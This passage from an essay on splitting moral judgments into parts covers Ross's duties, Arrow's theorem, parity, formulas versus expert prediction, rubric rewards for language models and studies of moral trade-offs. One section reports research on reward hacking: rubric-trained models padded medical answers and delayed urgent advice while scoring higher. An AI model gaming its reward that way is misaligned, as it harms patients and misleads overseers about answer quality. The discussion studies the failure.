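People can have circular preferences even when they haven't split a question into subquestions. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 students chose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

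A cleverer way to combine the rankings won't solve the problem completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet four conditions. For duties, they are as follows:

- The rule produces an overall ranking of the acts whatever the rankings by each duty happen to be.
- If every duty ranks one act above another, so does the overall ranking.
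- The overall order of two acts depends only on how each duty orders those two. Arrow's name for this is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from the independence of exchange rates.
- No duty is a dictator, meaning that its ranking of two acts always prevails whatever the other duties favour.

A duty is a dictator if it always comes first, and Ross's examples of the accident and the thousand units already show that neither promises nor beneficence is one. The woman could instead give up the third condition, for example by giving each act two points for every first place and one for every second. Each act then gets three points, so this only replaces the circle with a tie. In other cases, adding a fourth act that has no chance of winning can change which of the first three wins, much as kneeling did.

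Philosophers dispute whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that it applies to the choice between scientific theories, where accuracy, simplicity and scope take the place of voters. Thomas Kuhn had said that there is no uniquely correct rule for combining such criteria, and Okasha worried that there might be no acceptable rule at all. Michael Morreau replied that the first condition is too strong, because a theory can't become less simple while remaining the same theory, whereas a voter can change her mind about two candidates. Susan Hurley had made a similar point about conflicting values in 1985. The facts about an act fix how it ranks by each value, so a rule needn't handle rankings that those facts exclude.

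That is a good reply if the person who combines the rankings also knows the facts, but a root who receives only rankings doesn't know them. She must treat any two pairs of acts the same way if every duty orders them the same way, even when one pair concerns a cut artery and the other a grazed knee. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved that a result like Arrow's holds under roughly this restriction even for one fixed set of rankings, if they are varied enough.

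The coffee case shows the same problem without a theorem. Going to the café ranks first on fidelity, and helping the cyclist ranks first on beneficence. These rankings are the same whether the cyclist is bleeding to death or has grazed his knee, so a root who sees only the rankings can't reach Ross's verdict in the first case and the opposite verdict in the second.

### Sending up magnitudes

Okasha's solution, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings contain. Copies would report how much better one act is than another, on scales that can be compared between criteria.

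Numbers alone don't make the two copies' judgments comparable. Suppose the copy who considers fidelity gives the hospital 8 points and staying with the cyclist 2, while the copy who considers beneficence gives the hospital 3 and staying 7. The hospital wins by 11 to 9. If the second copy had expressed the same judgments on a scale twice as long, she would have given 6 and 14, and staying would have won by 16 to 14. Before the root can add the scores, someone has to decide how many points of help are worth one point of promise-keeping, and that requires weighing the two duties.

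She could give all the copies a common standard, such as leaving a stranger with a sprained ankle for an hour. One copy would judge how many such hours are as bad as leaving the friend alone, and another would judge how many are as bad as leaving the cyclist with a broken wrist. Neither would need to know about the other's duty, and the root would only have to compare two numbers.

This divides the weighing, at least in form, because no copy compares the friend with the cyclist. But it replaces one comparison with two, and it needs amounts where the original question needed only a verdict. The copy considering the cyclist has a fairly easy task, since a broken wrist and a sprained ankle are the same kind of harm, but the copy considering the friend has to weigh a promise against an injury, as the woman did. If the standard were a broken promise instead, the other copy would have that task.

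Comparing each duty with the standard saves work when there are many duties. Ten duties need ten comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, and copies can reuse the standard in later cases. The method helps less when two duties are closely matched, because if each copy's estimate could be wrong by a fifth, the two estimates may easily come out in the wrong order.

### Neither weightier nor equal

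So far the copies have always had to say which duty is weightier. But a copy who compares the solemn promise with the broken wrist might judge that neither is. The obvious interpretation is that the duties are equal, in which case the woman might as well toss a coin.

The small-improvement argument casts doubt on this. Suppose the friend would wait alone for 55 minutes instead of 60, which makes staying with the cyclist slightly better than it was. If going and staying had been equal before, staying should now be the better act, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights tips the scale. But the woman may find that she still can't call either act better, in which case the acts weren't equal to begin with.

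She may still be able to compare them. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Applied to the roadside, her argument starts from the fact that the promise clearly outweighs helping someone with a grazed knee. We then make the injury worse in very small steps until it is a broken wrist. No single step seems able to make two comparable things incomparable. So the promise and helping with the broken wrist are comparable too, although neither is weightier and they aren't equal.

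People distrust arguments by small steps because taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang thinks her argument is different, but John Broome treats cases like this as vague, meaning that it is indeterminate which option is better. Joseph Raz accepts that the options are incomparable. A simpler explanation is that one act is better and the woman can't tell which. If she is unsure at 60 minutes, she will naturally still be unsure at 55.

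Chang replies to this last explanation with the example of a person who tastes coffee and tea. The person may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. She has tasted both, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. This is convincing about drinks, because the drinker is the authority on what tastes better to her. But Ross thought that an agent's verdict about her overall duty was fallible even when she had studied the case thoroughly, so a Rossian can't easily rule out ignorance.

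The root can use the answer without settling this dispute. She can ask the copies for a range instead of an exact exchange rate. They might report that an hour without help for the cyclist could reasonably count for as little as 40 minutes of the friend's time alone, or as much as 75. Waits of 60 and 55 minutes both fall inside that range, which explains why the small improvement made no difference. Whichever rate in the range is used, the woman should stay with the cyclist if the friend's sister will arrive in half an hour, and go to the friend if the friend would be alone for two hours. The halving search would then look for the two ends of the range, and the copies wouldn't have to guess at a single point between them.

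A bracket can give a bad result when two acts are on a par. Suppose the woman can go to the hospital, stay with the cyclist, or stay and ring the ward so that a nurse can explain to her friend. Staying and ringing is clearly better than staying without ringing, but going is on a par with both. In the first match, one copy compares going with staying and ringing, tosses a coin, and advances going. In the next, another copy compares going with staying without ringing, tosses a coin, and advances staying without ringing. The bracket has now chosen an act that is worse than the one it eliminated in the first match. To prevent this, copies should return every act that no other act beats, which may require comparing every pair. Eight acts would then need 28 comparisons instead of seven.

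The root would receive two acts to compare, either going to the hospital or staying and ringing. If she suspects she is missing a fact, she can send the copies back to look for it. If she is satisfied that the acts are on a par, more copies won't help, and a narrow majority among them wouldn't be a reason to prefer either act. She may then do either without doing wrong, unless she has missed a weightier duty.

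Chang suggests in later work that a person in this position can commit herself to one of the options and so give herself a reason to choose it. The woman might decide to be a friend who always turns up. A copy could recommend this, but the commitment has to be hers because she will have to go on being that friend. If her answer will be used to train a model, she should record both that the acts were on a par and which one she chose. Otherwise the model will learn her choice as though she had found one duty weightier.

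## Dividing judgments that can be checked

University admissions committees also have a combining step, in which they turn an applicant's test scores, grades and letters into one judgment about how well she will do. Unlike the woman at the roadside, they can find out a few years later whether they were right. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used these outcomes to compare experts with simple formulas that combine the same information. More recently, researchers have run similar comparisons with language models.

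### A formula and an expert with the same file

The psychologist Paul Meehl began comparing expert judgment with formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed studies in which an expert read the numbers in a file and formed an overall judgment, while a formula multiplied each number by a fixed weight and added the results. The formulas predicted better. About ten years later Meehl knew of only one study that favoured the experts, and another psychologist disputed it, as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

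Dawes gives an example from his own department, psychology at the University of Oregon. In 1969 its faculty rated 111 graduate students who had arrived a few years earlier. Dawes measured how well the information available at admission predicted these ratings, using a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, though this comparison covered only 23 of the students. A formula that used an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students whose ratings had not been used to set its weights.

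A single department is weak evidence, but *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In every study, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from closely matched data. The experts sometimes had extra information, but the formula never did. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

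| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The difference is large for job performance and negligible in the last row, where the expert figure comes from only 161 students. Formulas with fitted weights also tend to predict more accurately for the people whose data were used to fit them than for anyone else. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still didn't predict better than the formulas.

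The results in medicine and psychology are similar but less dramatic. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) concluded that formulas almost always do at least as well as experts. That is still a good reason to use a formula, since it costs almost nothing to apply.

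One study that Dawes describes is especially relevant to a tree of subquestions because it separates judgments about the parts from the step that combines them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, since its weights came from the survival times. But no choice of weights could have predicted survival if the features had been useless.

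If the woman is like these doctors, bad weighing could cause most of her wrong verdicts, and a tree that only supplied facts would do little to correct them.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the loss to inconsistency. An expert may count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. This may be justified, since something about the first candidate might make her achievements more informative. Ross would expect a good judge of duties to vary the weights like this, because a duty's stringency depends on the situation. But in the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, experts' insights beyond a fixed formula added little or nothing to their accuracy. If moral judgment works the same way, some of the variation that feels like sensitivity to the situation is noise.

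### Weights chosen at random

The weights in a formula can be derived from the expert's own judgments. A psychologist records many of these judgments, finds the weights that best reproduce them, and then uses the formula in the expert's place. This is called bootstrapping, and the formula usually predicts better than the expert. In one study, formulas built this way were more accurate than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's general policy and leaves out her lapses.

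If so, the expert's weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and a colleague tested this with ten thousand formulas per study. They chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its direction, so that better grades, for example, always raised the prediction. They also tried giving all the factors equal weight. The numbers below are again correlations with the true outcome.

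| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

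Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both in every study. The judges helped a great deal by knowing which factors mattered and in which direction, but their views about how much each factor mattered added very little. Dawes concluded that the key is to know which factors to look at and then add them up.

This seems to help the woman. Ross has already told her what to consider, and everyone agrees that having made a promise is a reason to keep it and that someone's injury is a reason to help. Perhaps she can give the two duties equal weight and act on that basis.

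Unfortunately, the reason why weights matter so little in hiring doesn't carry over to dilemmas. Suppose one formula scores an act as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, where X is how well the act fulfils beneficence and Y how well it fulfils fidelity. Dawes points out that if X and Y are unrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank most acts similarly. But he adds that results like this hold as long as the factors aren't negatively correlated. If both vary equally and the correlation between them is *r*, the correlation between the two scores is

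(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

This is 0.8 when *r* is 0, 0.5 when *r* is −0.5, and 0 when *r* is −0.8. Good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores, so it hardly matters which counts for more. But when duties conflict, the act that does better on one duty does worse on the other, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

Equal weighting also needs a common scale. Dawes insists on standardising the factors first, which means measuring how far each applicant's score is from the average, relative to how much scores usually vary. Standardising duties would repeat the mistake that left a man bleeding in the road, when Postow's second rating put the most solemn promises level with the most urgent needs. A psychologist can assume this kind of equivalence between grades and test scores, then check the outcomes to see that it does no harm.

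### Separate scores, then a judgment

Experts often dislike formulas, and some researchers have tried to improve expert judgment without replacing it. The best-known attempt is the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony presented in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* in MIT Sloan Management Review. It grew out of Kahneman's work as a psychologist in the Israeli Army in 1956. He had noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their performance poorly, so he replaced them with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had.

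That much agrees with Meehl. But an intuitive judgment was also useful if the interviewer made it after giving the six scores, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction. The interviewer still made the overall judgment as a whole, but it improved because they had first considered each trait separately.

The protocol applies this to decisions such as whether to buy another company. The board lists a few key questions in advance, such as those about costs, hidden liabilities and the quality of the managers. A team scores each question using only the evidence on that question. Nobody discusses the purchase as a whole until all the scores are in, unless someone discovers something that settles the decision, such as accounting fraud. The board then discusses the purchase and votes.

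This is close to the tree in which copies report on the friend, the cyclist and the ambulance, and the woman decides. It also suggests improving that tree by having her wait until every copy has reported before she leans towards a verdict. According to the article, people form an impression from the first few facts, look for evidence that supports it, and are slow to change their minds. If the woman reads about her friend's cancer test first, she may treat everything about the cyclist as an argument for leaving him.

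Each member of the team has to ignore how important their topic is and say only how strongly the evidence on it favours the purchase. This division makes sense when the topic is managers, since one person can judge how good the managers are without knowing how much good managers matter. A copy could similarly judge how serious the promise is compared with other promises. But if the woman asks how strongly the promise favours going to the hospital, the copy can hardly answer without saying something about how stringent the promise is.

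The article advises against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because the criteria may interact. Executives' rejection of fixed weights isn't evidence that the weights work badly. Interaction between criteria is the problem of independence, and it would be a good reason to avoid fixed weights if experts could spot the interactions, but the hiring studies give little sign that they can. Interactions may be more common in ethics, as when Tom's enjoyment of his party counted for less because he was spending stolen money on it. Dawes's formulas work best when a higher score on one factor predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are.

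There is also little evidence for the protocol itself. The article's main example is a venture capital firm whose members thought the protocol had led them to better decisions in several cases, but measurable effects would take years to appear. Kahneman's work with recruits is better evidence, but it shows that intuition used late helps to predict soldiers' performance, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to invest.

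### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought tried dividing judgments among people who knew very little about the whole. In an experiment it described in 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether the step was valid. The participants exposed some of the bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about individual steps, so Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

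The errors here were in the subanswers, and the combining rule could compound them. Suppose an argument is accepted only if every step passes, and participants wrongly reject each sound step 20% of the time, independently of the others. A sound argument with five steps then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being accepted. Applying this rule requires no weighing, but the subanswers must be very reliable.

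In 2023 Ought published a paper on iterated decomposition, a way to improve programs that split a question among several calls to a language model. The developer runs the program on questions with known answers, looks for the step that failed, and rewrites it or divides it further. Compared with programs that divided the work less, the resulting programs raised accuracy from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for evaluating whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about research papers on language processing.

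All three tasks mostly involve finding and interpreting information in a document, so the approach would suit the copy who looks up what first aid can do for a deep cut. It would be harder to use on the copy who weighs the cut against the promise, because the developer finds a failing step by starting from an answer she knows is wrong. If the woman disagrees with her tree's answer about the hospital, she can trace the disagreement to a particular step, but the mistake may be her own.

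### Checklists for a language model

Most recent work on combining divided judgments concerns the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A program can score the answer to a sum, but not medical advice. So researchers write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and have another language model judge the answer against it.

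The rubric divides the judgment, but the training needs a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of producing it. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights of those that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. They gave a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the second method, the judge sees the whole checklist, with a label for the importance of each criterion, and rates the answer from 1 to 10.

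The single rating did better overall, the reverse of what Meehl found, and Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums "can be brittle", though they are easier to interpret. The checklist still helped a lot when the judge gave a single rating, just as listing the parts before judging the whole helped Kahneman's interviewers. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations scored using physicians' criteria. A model trained on overall ratings with no checklist scored 23.9%. The score was 32.0% with a checklist that a language model wrote unaided, and 35.9% with one based on a good reference answer.

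A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), describes what can go wrong with the sum. It reports training a small model on medical checklists and measuring the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells a patient to get emergency help.

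| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the reply was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance came only after more than 2,000 characters.

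When criteria are added together, however, meeting some can make up for missing others. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, an answer that misses an essential point can make up the whole loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one. A reminder to drink water is much easier to produce than a correct decision about whether the baby needs a hospital. The researchers tested this incentive by editing answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Naming one more specific item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

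Cutting the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length alone didn't explain the loss. Combining the same criteria differently did help. Replacing the sum with one overall score recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third. In the last row of the table, each group also has a clause that cancels its credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. That model recovered about 38% of the loss, roughly the same as with one overall score.

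All three scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Language models, not clinicians, graded the answers, and the trained models were small. When two other judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model on medical questions but the trained one for creative writing and ordinary conversation. This is good evidence that the combining step can produce bad results from sound subanswers, but not that a weighted sum always does.

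Adding works well for graduate students and badly here mainly, I think, because the applicants in Dawes's studies couldn't reshape themselves to suit the formula. Training changes the model's answers in whatever direction raises the score, so it pushes the model toward answers that the formula overrates. A formula can therefore be accurate about the cases that happen to come up and still be a poor training target.

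So the woman is safer adding up weighted duties to choose between two acts than rewarding a model for high totals. A model scored against Ross's list might leave the cyclist bleeding and earn points by thanking the bystanders and promising to read a book about first aid. Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, is less vulnerable to this problem because the model learns to predict her answers rather than to earn high scores from her.

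Grouping doesn't solve her problem either. It suits a single duty, since helping the cyclist might require both pressing on the wound and calling an ambulance, and doing one well doesn't make up for doing the other badly. But if fidelity and beneficence were in the same group, she would get no credit whichever act she chose, because no act satisfies both.

### Choices hidden in a sum

Even a sum with agreed weights leaves room for judgment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives credit for every fault an answer avoids. Suppose a checklist has three desirable features and one fault, each with a weight of 1. An empty answer has none of the desirable features but avoids the fault, so it scores 1/4. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points for faults instead, so the empty answer scores 0. Someone who applied these formulas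 to duties would have to decide whether a person who does nothing earns credit for not injuring anyone.

Rubrics also have the problem that arose when the copies scored fidelity and beneficence on scales of different lengths. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequal amounts to the reward, even when the judge correctly tells good answers from bad on each criterion.

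Rubric designers can set the weights themselves, learn them from people's preferences, or adjust them during training. In medicine, they can then check whether physicians endorse the resulting model's advice, but when weighing conflicting duties, they would be checking one set of moral judgments against another.

### What to do without an outcome

Dawes considered cases in which nobody can measure the outcome. A graduate school might want students who will fulfil their potential as professionals, but it has no precise definition of this and would have to wait twenty years to measure it. He thought the school could still expect intelligence and past achievement to help, and should therefore add up scores for these instead of relying on an overall impression.

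His most striking example is a moral one. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they believed would more reliably stop someone from shooting back. Opponents replied that these bullets caused terrible injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to support their positions. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, divided the question instead. They asked the policymakers what mattered and arrived at three criteria: stopping a gunman, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. The bullet with the highest total was better at stopping people than the police's existing ammunition and less likely to injure them, and the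 city council accepted it.

This is probably the best real example of a divided moral question in the literature, and the division clearly helped. Once the experts had rated the bullets separately, everyone could see that stopping power and injury didn't always go together. But the weights mattered less than it appears. A bullet that is better than the old one in every respect beats it under any weights. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to another bullet on the list, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of those eight. To choose among them, the city had to decide how much injury was acceptable for more stopping power, and it settled this by the convention of equal weighting.

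Equal weighting wasn't neutral either. The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once. Ross's list of duties has the same problem. If each duty gets an equal weight, merging self-improvement with beneficence changes how much doing good counts against keeping a promise. Whether he had seven basic duties or five therefore matters here, though it didn't matter much earlier.

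Easy cases can still be used to test a method of weighing. Nearly everybody agrees about the coffee and the severed artery, so a method fails if it implies that the woman should go to the café. The cautious rule for Postow's ratings failed a similar test. But many exchange rates give the same answers about the severed artery and the grazed knee while giving different answers about the broken wrist.

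Another test that needs no outcome is to check whether judgments are consistent. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same cases to several people who do the same job and compares their answers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, evaluations by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. The woman could run a similar audit with two fresh copies and a hundred dilemmas. If the copies reached opposite verdicts on twenty, at least one would be wrong each time. She would then know that at least 20 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of at least 10%, even if she didn't know the right answer to any of the dilemmas.

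A defender of the tree can build a good case on this. Inconsistent weighting seems to be a large part of why experts do worse than formulas in hiring, and a formula fitted to an expert's own judgments usually does better than the expert. The woman could have a formula fitted to her verdicts, as psychologists fit weighted models to people's moral choices. It would never favour her friend just because she was tired or had read about the hospital first. If random lapses are as common in moral judgment as in hiring, using the formula could help her follow her own values considerably more faithfully than she does unaided.

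The audit gives only a minimum, because it can't detect a bias that both copies share. Programs trained on ethicists' verdicts have the same limit, since a perfect score means only that they agree with the ethicists. Each of Dawes's ten thousand random formulas was perfectly consistent, and he could tell which were better only because the students eventually got their grades. Ten thousand random formulas for weighing duties would be just as consistent, but they would disagree about whether the woman should go to the hospital.

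## How people trade one moral value against another

Psychologists have also studied how people weigh moral values in cases where no later outcome can show who was right. Their experiments don't settle whether the woman should go to the hospital, but they offer some evidence about how she reaches her decision. If she works out the weight of each duty separately, copies could do parts of that work for her, but there may be no such work to divide if the weights exist only in a psychologist's description of her verdicts.

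### How many civilians to bomb

Most experimental dilemmas allow only two answers. In the best-known one, a person can push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers, or let the workers die. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that also allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war that the rulers of country B started against the wishes of their own civilians. If A fights only B's army, six million conscripted soldiers will die. A can shorten the war by bombing civilians. If it kills four million of them, B will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. Participants could choose either extreme or one of three compromises, such as killing two million civilians and letting three million soldiers die.

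In Ross's terms, the duty not to injure the civilians conflicts with the duty to help the soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues wrote 21 versions of the conflict, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Bombing therefore always reduced total deaths, but sometimes only slightly. In 2016, 1,745 American adults answered every version twice online, once as described above and once after learning either that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered.

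When the soldiers had not volunteered and the civilians had not supported the war, 64% of participants chose a compromise at least once. Another 17% always chose to save the most lives, however many civilians died, 14% never killed any civilians, and 6% switched between the two extremes. On average, people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They also sacrificed more civilians when the civilians had supported the war, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered.

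These results are hard to reconcile with a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He had proposed that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against anything else. When people reason more slowly, they count lives and favour the opposite extreme, so on his theory a compromise should never seem right. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of the theory explains why people's compromises are so consistent with each other. The 14% who never killed a civilian may well have been responding to an alarm of this kind. But most participants seem to treat not harming as Ross did, as a weighty duty that other duties can sometimes outweigh.

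### Checking 21 answers for contradictions

Guzmán and colleagues measured consistency by a standard from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a participant bombs all four million civilians in the version above and saves six million soldiers. She could have spared one million civilians and saved four million soldiers, so she evidently thinks a million civilians are worth no more than two million soldiers. In another version, seven million soldiers and two million civilians are at risk. She spares one million civilians and saves three million soldiers, though she could have saved all seven million soldiers by sparing no civilians. She now treats a million civilians as worth at least four million soldiers. If saving more people is better, no ranking of the outcomes can fit both choices.

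The 21 versions allow up to 152 such contradictions, some involving chains of several choices. The table shows the results when neither group was willing, with results from simulated participants for comparison.

| Who answered | No contradictions | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
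| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

People who give the same extreme answer every time can't contradict themselves, so consistency can only be tested in people who compromised. Those people were more consistent than even the simulated participants who made only one mistake.

### A ranking that nobody sees

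Guzmán and colleagues attribute this consistency to a three-part "moral trade-off system". The first part gives each moral consideration a weight and builds a temporary ranking of every outcome the person can imagine, from most to least right. The second works out which outcomes are available, and the third selects the highest-ranked of these. People are aware only of the result, a feeling that the selected option is right, just as they see an object without being aware of how their brain identified it.

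The researchers fitted a formula for the ranking to the participants' average answers. With one constant rounded to 2, it is

V = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where *c* is the number of civilians spared in millions, *s* is the number of soldiers saved in millions, and α is the weight of the civilians. When neither group was willing, α was 0.61. The five options then score as follows.

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Score |
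|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0 | 1.56 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1.98 |
| 2 million | 3 million | 2.19 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 million | 1.53 |

The middle option scores highest because the formula uses square roots, so the first million lives in each group add more to the score than the last million. When equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, one more civilian counts as much in the formula as about 1.25 more soldiers. This figure rises to about 2 if the soldiers volunteered and falls to about 1 if the civilians supported the war. A copy who wanted to reuse it in another case would therefore need to know what each group had consented to.

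The formula describes an average, which would look like a compromise even if half the people killed every civilian and the other half killed none. The evidence that individuals rank outcomes consistently is much better, because the researchers counted each person's contradictions separately.

There is less support for the claim that all this happens outside awareness. Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning couldn't produce such consistent compromises, because a participant would have to remember up to 435 comparisons between outcomes and check each new answer against them. But she could decide to go halfway every time. Apart from rounding, someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers never contradicts herself, since her choices always maximise the product of the two numbers. Participants as a group were more flexible, saving a larger share of the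 soldiers when saving each one required sacrificing fewer civilians. Still, a person could deliberately adjust a simple rule, and researchers couldn't tell from her answers whether she had.

If the weighing really is hidden, the woman's copies can list the acts open to her and find out what she promised, but none of them can tell by introspection how much weight she gives a promise. Each copy can only judge a whole case, so the root would have to estimate the weights from many such judgments, as psychologists do.

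### Predicting choices from weighted features

Weights estimated from people's verdicts can predict choices quite well. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people which of two groups a self-driving car should save, and collected about forty million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyses the fifteen million in which both groups were pedestrians. One of its models gives a fixed value to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and adds up the values in each group. It then subtracts a penalty if the car would have to swerve to save the group, and another if the group is crossing illegally.

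This model predicted 75.6% of the choices with only 22 adjustable numbers, while a neural network with more than 3,000 predicted 76.8%. Because people disagree about the same dilemmas, no model could have predicted much more than 80%.

The model still made some large errors. When a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally, the two penalties together could outweigh the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that about 70% of people would make a choice that only 30% made. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding an extra weight for humans whenever the choice was between humans and animals.

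Another error came from adding values that aren't independent. Suppose people choose between saving a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with another woman beside each of them. In an added-up score, the extra women cancel out. People treated the two choices alike unless the girl's group was crossing illegally, in which case they were less willing to save her if she had an adult with her. A new experiment largely confirmed this pattern. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that people readily excuse a child, but not an adult, for breaking the law. A copy who struck out the extra women, as Franklin struck out equal reasons, would have missed this effect.

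In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg estimated separate weights for each person, whereas the Moral Machine models describe a population. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that offers free online tools, published the study on its own website without peer review. The 359 American participants each rated the immorality of about 130 acts from 0 to 5. In one, someone borrows money and tells a friend he will repay it within 30 days, knowing it will take 90. Two language models had already rated how far each act involved considerations such as dishonesty or emotional pain, and a human settled their larger disagreements. Over and Greenberg then used regression to estimate how much each consideration counted for each participant.

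More than half the participants relied on eight or fewer of the fifteen considerations, though which ones varied from person to person. For the median participant, the weights explained just under half (47%) of the variation in ratings, which is respectable for such a simple formula. Participants rated one act at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would choose between conflicting duties.

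A consideration can get a weight of zero even if the person cares about it, because others on the list already cover it. Over and Greenberg dropped physical pain because it rarely improved the predictions once they had included the other considerations, though presumably most of their participants care about pain.

### Describing a judgment from outside

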